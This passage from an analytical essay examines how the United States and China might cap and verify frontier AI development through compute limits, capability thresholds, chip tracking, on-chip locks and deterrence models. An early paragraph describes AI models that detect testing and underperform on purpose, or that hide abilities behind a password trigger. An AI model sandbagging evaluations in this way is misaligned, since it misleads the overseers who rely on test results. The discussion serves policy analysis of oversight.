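Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute, and Amodei also prefers capability thresholds. A ban on models that can design a pathogen applies whether a developer achieved that capability with more chips, a better algorithm or longer reasoning.

A developer can't test a model before training it, so it may learn that it has exceeded a capability limit only after doing so. Its rival then has to decide whether to believe the breach was an accident.

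Even a finished model's capabilities are hard to measure. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that succeeds at a certain cyberattack more than one time in five, and testers give each model 50 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent is within the limit, but has a 12 percent chance of succeeding more than ten times and appearing to break it. A model with a true rate of 25 percent breaks the limit, but has a 26 percent chance of appearing to comply.

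With 500 attempts, each kind of mistake happens less than 1 percent of the time. But more attempts won't help if the testers get less out of the model than its users will. Better instructions, better tools or more computing time can raise a model's score, and people keep finding such improvements after a test is over. Rival governments would have to agree on the testing conditions as well as the score, and they might agree on conditions that make their own models look harmless.

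A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It might do badly on purpose if training has given it goals that a good score would hinder. Its developer might also train it to hide an ability until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but they can't easily prove that the results show a model's full ability.

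This matters in the stag hunt, where A stops only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Suppose A is 60 percent sure that B is keeping its promise, and B's model then appears to comply in the 50-attempt test. With the error rates above, A becomes 83 percent sure and stops. But if A suspects that a forbidden model would hide its ability well enough to appear compliant 80 percent of the time, the same result leaves A only 62 percent sure, and it races. A test can give much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and A needs evidence that B's model lacks the forbidden ability.

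A ban on automated AI research would target a particularly important capability. If AI systems can improve AI without much human help, progress could become too fast for any agreement to keep up, and the systems could find efficient methods that make compute caps obsolete. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before this point. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and there is no obvious line between assistance and automation. A treaty could require a person to approve each experiment, and those approvals could be counted, but a company could comply with little real review by hiring someone to approve a thousand a day.

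### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a different design in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks should happen. In this scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July.

The scenario's two governments make their deal in 2029. All new training stops, but companies can keep running their existing models. Owners of computing power declare what they have. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s declare first. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s.

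This is far looser than the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 2,800 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. Plan A allows this because it doesn't aim to find every chip. It predicts that each government will become confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute, and that a secret project with so little would fall behind the public ones. It helps that, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 percent of AI compute is in data centres large enough to declare.

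Training resumes in 2030 under new rules. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the models' parameters private so that secret projects can't copy them. There is also a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together, at the same rate, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It stops rising in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts in every field. In 2040, after five years of work on making AI trustworthy, a careful advance towards superintelligence begins.

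Scher and colleagues would restrict both training compute and research, while Plan A would hold back algorithms but let compute grow. Hamamoto reports that the scenario has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, while the declaration threshold implies only about 280 million in 2029. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one author explains that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. Governments can also switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

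*Additional research for Plan A* mentions Tom Davidson's criticism of this growth in computing power. He calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to capability research if the deal broke down. The post suggests a variant that limits compute instead, which it acknowledges would be easier to enforce.

The first year of Plan A has the clearest rule in either design. Nobody may train anything new, so the parties have no threshold to argue about, only the distinction between training a model and running one. After 2030 the rules depend much more on judgement. If one country dislikes another's research, the two talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that there is no procedure for settling such a dispute before the two sides start threatening to destroy each other's data centres. One of the scenario's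 authors replies in the comments that governments would have to muddle through case by case, and that even this would be a significant improvement.

Openness would probably help, since at present the governments can't see each other's research at all. But openness alone doesn't establish what counts as a breach. Each government could watch the other train a powerful model, know that the other knew it was watching, and still not know whether the other expected it to object.

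The 2035 ceiling of "top human experts in every field" raises the same problem in a more serious form. It is a capability limit, so it is hard to measure, and on the scenario's default path AI progresses from that level to superintelligence in only two months. If two governments spent ten weeks arguing about whether a model had reached the ceiling, a developer that carried on in the meantime could already have built superintelligence.

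### Agreeing on a pace

Plan A's rising ceiling sets an agreed pace. Morris and Shin's example of two people on a long street suggests that rivals will struggle to coordinate if each sets its pace by its own view of the danger. A published schedule avoids this problem because everyone reads the same figures, but it has to specify what it limits.

Compute is the easiest thing to schedule. If the parties want effective compute to grow by a factor k each year, they should multiply the cap each year by k/g. Suppose they want it to double and believe that efficiency triples. They then cut the cap by a third each year. If efficiency really improves sixfold, effective compute grows by

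(2/3) × 6 = 4

times a year instead of 2. After three years it is 64 times what it was, and they had meant it to be 8. Everyone has kept the agreement to the letter.

A schedule of capabilities wouldn't drift like this. The parties would name the tests a model may pass in each year and revise the list together. But models might fail the tests on purpose, and the parties would have to write some tests for abilities that no model yet has. They could combine the two approaches by setting a schedule for compute and correcting it each year based on test results. Both parties would have to accept each correction, including the party it hurt more.

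### Smaller promises

Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say there is no political will yet for their MIRI draft, and Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto. Governments might start with something simpler.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, proposes that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Its author argues that AI which improves itself will need huge amounts of new computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Data centres of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, and the two governments are unlikely to disagree about what a gigawatt is.

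A limit on new gigawatts of data-centre capacity would not restrict existing data centres. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, the owner of an existing data centre can double its computing power by replacing the chips. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research. In the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If it stopped serving customers, it could almost double its research compute without building anything.

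Gan also assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, turning the customers away would speed up progress by only about 38 percent. But the same assumption makes limits on compute less effective. Halving a lab's research compute would leave it at 71 percent of its former pace, and a treaty would have to take away three quarters of the compute to halve the pace. The fourfold figure is an assumption, as is the view that a limit on data centres would slow progress in proportion.

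Governments could also limit how companies use their compute, for example by letting them use no more than 20 percent of it for research and development. This would stop a company from moving more than that share of its chips into research, but its total compute could still grow. A company with five times as many chips could use as much compute for research as it had once used for everything. A limit on gigawatts would restrict that growth but not how the chips are used, so each limit would partly fill the gap left by the other. A limit on use is harder to define, however, because a company can learn a lot from its customers' work and may itself be one of its biggest customers.

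A single red line would restrict developers even less. If governments agreed only that no model may be able to break into a well-defended computer network by itself, developers could still build larger data centres, find better algorithms and make progress on biology or AI research. They might also have trouble keeping to the agreement, because a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at attacking programs. A developer would be tempted to train its model to refuse such requests and declare that it had complied, even though the model might still be able to carry them out. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that such safeguards are trivial to remove from a model whose parameters are public. The agreement would have to specify whether a model must be unable to carry out such attacks or must only refuse to.

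A red line might work better as a trigger than as the limit itself. For example, two governments could agree that if any model breaks into a test network, the compute cap falls by a factor of ten. A successful break-in is difficult to dispute, and the parties would then have to obey a numerical limit. They would agree to the cut before either knew whose model would cause it, which is probably when they would be most willing to accept it. A developer would still have a reason not to report its model's success, so the trigger would need testers who don't work for the developer.

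## Checking compliance and sharing the result

If the United States and China agree on a compute cap, each government needs to know four things: which chips the other has and where they are, whether the other has left any out of its declaration, what the declared chips are doing, and whether both governments have seen the same findings. Confidence about one of these doesn't make up for doubt about another. If inspectors prove that every declared Chinese chip obeys the cap, but American officials think there is a 40 percent chance of a hidden cluster, they can be at most 60 percent sure that China is complying. That is below the two-thirds confidence the United States needs to cooperate in the stag hunt, so it races.

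*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most verification methods needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table draws on both papers and gives rough estimates of how long it would take to detect a breach.

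| Link | Possible now, with access | Still in development | Time to notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared chips** | Inspections, cameras, sales records | Chips that prove their own location | Hours on camera, otherwise the next visit |
| **Undeclared chips** | Satellites, electricity records, interviews, spies | Ways to find small sites | Weeks to years, or never |
| **What chips are doing** | Inspectors on site, coarse power data | Network taps, rerunning work, counters on chips | About a day in the best tests |
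| **Shared finding** | Joint reports | Automatic shared records | The date of the next report |

### Counting the declared chips

Each government would start by declaring its chips and the buildings that hold them. Developers' reports about themselves don't replace outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors would count the chips, compare them with the makers' sales records, and install cameras to make sure none leave.

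New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret today.

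The time a chip takes to answer a server could also help to prove where the chip is. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's coded question within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The answer reveals only a rough location, which a government may find easier to accept than a visit. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the answers from somewhere else.

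### Looking for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the link most likely to fail. They report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could then contain at most that many chips, and probably fewer.

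Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had found the buildings that hold only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one check among several. They work well for data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment stands out. In one test, a program searching these pictures found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

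Electricity records have a similar problem, since a steady load of 10 megawatts might also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were hiding it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research suggests.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the cap. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft, a hidden cluster would reach these caps in the following times.

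| Compute cap | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

A low cap leaves more margin for error about which models are dangerous, but it is much harder to check. A cluster that satellites can barely find could exceed the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. But a model just over the cap would be weaker than many that already exist, and its makers would have to keep going in secret for much longer to gain a dangerous lead.

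Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies on hidden projects staying small compared with the public ones. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The reader puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. One of the scenario's authors replied that this figure doesn't yet allow for the chance of detection once the project is running.

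People may expose a secret project that satellites miss, because it needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes and chip tracking could work even if a developer spread its training over many small clusters. It also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear site with its plans. The same comparison could reveal a hidden room in a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. But nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward, so a treaty can't rely on whistleblowers to expose violations quickly.

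If inspectors can track every new chip, they only need to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. Until then, each month of production adds to the number they may have to find.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A developer can still break the cap using a data centre that everyone knows about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

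Scher and Thiergart suggest a method called compute accounting, in which the owner records what every chip does, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and both work out whether the unconfirmed hours could add up to a breach. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors confirm 99 percent of a month's work. The other 1 percent is 72,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, or a quarter of the MIRI cap. In a data centre ten times as large, the unconfirmed 1 percent would be enough for about two and a half times the cap, so the largest sites need the most thorough checks.

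Power meters are one way to confirm the record. In most large training runs, the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can find training hidden in work that the owner has declared as inference. The method detected most long runs within a day even when the owner tried to disguise the training, though one kind of disguise weakened it. Its statistical test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the meter runs, which matters for an agreement meant to last years. The finding applies only to training in which the chips work in step.

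False alarms can make even an accurate detector useless. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training correctly 95 percent of the time in data centres whose owners cooperated. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless jobs, a site running 10,000 of them a month would produce 500 false alarms.

Inspectors could settle many of these by running some of the work again. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system of this kind that owners could add to existing data centres. Taps on the network cables record what enters and leaves a group of chips, and the owner declares which program produced each output. Inspectors then rerun a random sample and see whether the results match. If they rerun a share s of the records and n of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

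1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose hidden training leaves 10,000 false records a day, and inspectors rerun one record in 10,000. They would have a 63 percent chance of detecting the training within a day and a 95 percent chance within three days. They would probably miss training that left only a few false records, but a large training run needs many.

This verification technology is still at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own trial on one rack of Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry build shared test sites and one fully verifiable data centre.

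A cruder option is to restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but slow links to everything else. Slow links can carry short answers to customers' questions, but they hinder large training runs, in which chips exchange far bigger updates. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so a limit that works now may need tightening later.

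### Giving both sides the same finding

Both governments also have to receive the finding, for the same reason that A couldn't rely on its own intelligence report in the stag hunt. Evidence from satellites and spies is hard to share because governments are reluctant to reveal what they saw and how.

In February 1993 the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite photographs of a concealed nuclear waste site in North Korea, so each board member knew that the others had seen the evidence. North Korea still didn't cooperate, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Part III* of a series of reports on governing AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies to pass evidence to an international AI body in much the same way.

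Measuring equipment could give both governments the same data from the start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that taps all the traffic in and out of a group of chips. Passive splitters, which contain no software to tamper with, send a copy of the light in the optical cables to recording equipment. The record consists of hashes, short codes calculated from the data. Changing the data would change the hash, but an inspector can't recover the data from the hash.

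The two sides also need to choose which records to rerun without either steering the choice. In a standard method, each side picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Each side knows that the choice was random, and knows that the other knows it too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

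Inspectors from both countries could do much of this without new technology by publishing a joint statement on the first of every month. Both governments would then notice at once if a statement failed to appear. Each statement should report its findings separately. For instance, it could say that no declared site exceeded the cap, then describe how thoroughly the inspectors had searched for undeclared sites. A simple "no violation found" could reassure one government much more than the other.

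### Chips that enforce the limit

A monitoring system can report a breach only after it has begun. Engineers might instead build the limit into the chips. In one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass through. It can keep a signed count of the chip's operations, which helps with verification, or stop the chip at an agreed number, which enforces the cap. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

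Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements that rely only on verification may be less stable than ones whose hardware also enforces the limit, because they give a defector a longer head start. A government that decides to race can use all its chips the same day if they only report their activity. If the chips enforce the cap, it first has to replace or break into them, and its rival may notice before any training starts.

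When an agreement is enforced by locks on chips, who leads after a breach can depend on whether the other side may unlock its own chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A notices a breach by B after 60 days, with or without enforcement. With verification alone, B gets a 60-day lead. With enforcement, suppose B needs 90 days to break the locks on its chips. If the agreement lets A unlock its own chips as soon as it discovers the breach, A starts on day 60 and is 30 days ahead. If A has to break its locks too, it can't start until day 150, and B again leads by 60 days.

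Much of the benefit therefore depends on the rule for unlocking the chips of the side that kept its promise. Some designs require every government in a group to approve a change, which would let B veto A's response. If A could unlock its chips just by accusing B of a breach, it could make a false accusation as an excuse to race. Requiring a joint finding by inspectors might prevent this, as long as B's inspectors couldn't block the finding.

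The locks also have to withstand a state that has the chips in its own buildings and years to work on them. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to examine about one in every thousand finished devices. This would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. A single compromised device would have a 99.9 percent chance of getting through, and one may be enough to steal a powerful model, though training a new model in secret would take far more devices. Ansari thinks the right standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no hardware will keep out every state forever.

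Each government would also have to trust whoever made the locks. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about a chip designed in California. The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Even a lock without a backdoor gives foreigners some power to shut down another country's computers, which Ansari expects many governments to find unacceptable.

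The greatest difficulty may be time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If leading chip companies began at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, chip production could spread to more countries and become harder to oversee. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

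### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It includes no checks on compliance and gives no one the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

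The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

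The lack of inspections also left the Soviet side misinformed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own until he visited American sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention was signed, but without inspections this hadn't reassured Soviet officials like Alibek.

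A compute cap is easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because frontier AI needs thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, while a biological weapons laboratory can be small and resemble a vaccine factory. This advantage will shrink if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

### When inspection is a threat

Members of the convention spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would put national security and companies' secrets at risk without doing much to catch cheats.

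Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of objection explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. Under an agreement, each side must reveal enough to assure the other that it is complying, but not so much that the other can use the information to attack or gain an advantage. Sometimes no amount of openness meets both conditions. Two states may then keep arming even though both would prefer the agreement and neither intends to cheat.

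Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition between great powers from 1919 to 1939, and the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows why a government might fear inspectors. While looking for banned weapons, UN inspectors also learned about the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to gather information, some of which reportedly helped select targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

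The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem for some weapons by limiting what they could check from a distance. Their 1972 agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers, which each side could count by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which would have required much closer inspection to count.

### Whether private checks solve the problem for AI

Inspections of AI developers could reveal where a strike or sabotage would do most damage, how close a developer is to its rivals, or how it trains its models. Training methods are especially hard to protect, because an inspector could remember a valuable idea after leaving.

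For declared data centres, the newer techniques could solve much of this. A power meter or a limit on cables reveals little about a model, and hashes let inspectors check a record without reading most of it. But rerunning a sample means processing the owner's program, and perhaps its customers' data, on somebody's computer. Scher and Thiergart say this would take a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip, could instead confirm that a run stayed below the cap without revealing the model. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips couldn't yet cover work spread over many chips, and researchers have repeatedly broken into similar protections on ordinary processors.

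Declaring the location of a large data centre reveals little, because satellites can usually find it anyway. A list showing which sites hold the most chips would be more useful to an attacker. Inspectors could publicly confirm a country's total number of chips and keep the figure for each site confidential, though both governments would still have to trust the inspectors.

These techniques don't solve the problem of undeclared chips. Inspectors can't attach a meter to a cluster they haven't found, and the device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* isn't meant for this problem. To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors might have to enter a military base or an intelligence agency, where a government has the most reason to refuse them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, with rules to protect unrelated secrets, but no member requested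 such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. So the most progress on privacy has come in checking declared chips, which was already the easier task.

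## Deterring a secret breach

Inspectors might take months to find a hidden cluster, or never find it. A government considering one has to guess how far it would get before anybody noticed, and what its rival would do then. The rival has to act within the response window, the time it has to respond before a breakout becomes decisive.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates this window for a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and other inputs are assumptions. The results show how the parts of an agreement affect one another, but they don't predict how long an agreement would last.

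### How long a leader could pause alone

The follower makes progress by doing its own research and learning what the leader has discovered. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so the follower's progress slows.

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of capability. Each month the follower gains 1 point from its own research and learns 13 percent of whatever gap remains. At first it gains 4.9 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in about six months. But after six months it is still almost 10 points behind and gaining little more than 2 points a month. It catches up after

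ln(1 + 3.9) / 0.13 ≈ 12 months,

where 3.9 is the ratio of learning to own research at the start.

Gan takes both the 12 months and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, and calculates from them that the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the true share is lower, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

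A year's pause could still be valuable. In the model, if the leader spends it on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent, assuming the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead using slightly less than 1 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, but its lead would shrink until it had no time to react to anything. Slowing down at the wrong stage can be worse than racing. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance of a catastrophe to 97 percent, because it slows the leader in the late stages, when AI systems are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch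 up.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

A pause by both countries can last longer, since neither is catching up. Gan gives the two governments these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs come from assumptions about what each government values. Survival is worth 1 and control of the future is worth 4. The two governments share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

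This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. Let m be the rate at which monitors would discover a breakout, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of discovering a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Otherwise the country that broke out gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

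3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which gives m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.056. At the start of the pause, a rate between 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month is high enough to deter cheating and low enough for both countries to accept. At 0.032, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

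The deterrent is weak. It requires only a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, because a country that cheats can gain 0.7 but stands to lose 1.5. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to below 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, at more than three times the cost that either country would accept. The agreement therefore depends on both governments weighing the odds roughly as the model assumes. A leader who valued control of the future at 10 instead of 4 might well cheat.

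Even with monitoring, a country that expects its rival to advance does best by advancing too. Cooperation therefore isn't certain, because racing remains an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause would therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that started on the first day, and would need much less time to catch up.

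| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. This happens when the window drops below 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, at month 18.9. Inspectors who could reliably detect a breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The parties would have to require faster detection as the pause went on, or agree to end it sooner.

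Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never possible |
| **The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it** | Never possible |

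Matching safety research helps by making cooperation safer. If the chance of a catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, cooperation is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. With cheaper monitoring, the agreement still holds at month 31.8, because so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

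The last row is more worrying because a follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could start only if monitoring became cheaper. Gan usually assumes that the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That figure may be too low for China.

If an agreement also stopped the growth of compute, the time inspectors have to detect a secret breach would stop shrinking, though the model doesn't cover this case. Plan A's five-year pause would follow years of rapid growth in computing power, so its inspectors would start with less time unless the gap between the countries had widened.

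The model treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader, which may overstate the danger. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's data centres.

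### Whether the other side would restart

A government that discovers a breakout has to restart a race that it thinks could end in catastrophe. With the payoffs above, it does so because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks from the rest of the model, in which a race that starts on the first day has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so the threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Under these higher risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

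So the fear that makes governments want an agreement can also make their threats less convincing. It matters what the follower believes, too. For deterrence to work, the chance of timely discovery multiplied by the chance that the leader would then restart has to be at least 32 percent. If the countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, the follower has to be this sure that the leader would restart:

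| | Chance of timely discovery | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 49% | 65% |
| **Month 12** | 38% | 84% |
| **Month 18** | 33% | 98% |

A private warning from the leader might not create such confidence, especially late in the pause. The two countries could instead agree that a public finding by the inspectors ends the pause for both on a stated date. The leader would then have to decide to keep waiting, and its companies would already be preparing to restart. Gan's model assumes that findings are true and public. In practice, a false finding might end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

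### Sanctions on those who break a pledge

A breakout would be less attractive if it led to a penalty as well as a return to racing. Suppose a sanction takes another 1.0 from the country that cheats, as much as the race is worth. By the same formula, the two countries then need a window of 4.4 months instead of 6.9, and the agreement can last until about month 30. If the follower thinks the sanction has only a 50% chance of being imposed, the agreement can last until sometime between months 25 and 26.

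*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies sanctions that apply only to developers that have made a promise. In its model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, but a reckless winner may lose everything in a disaster.

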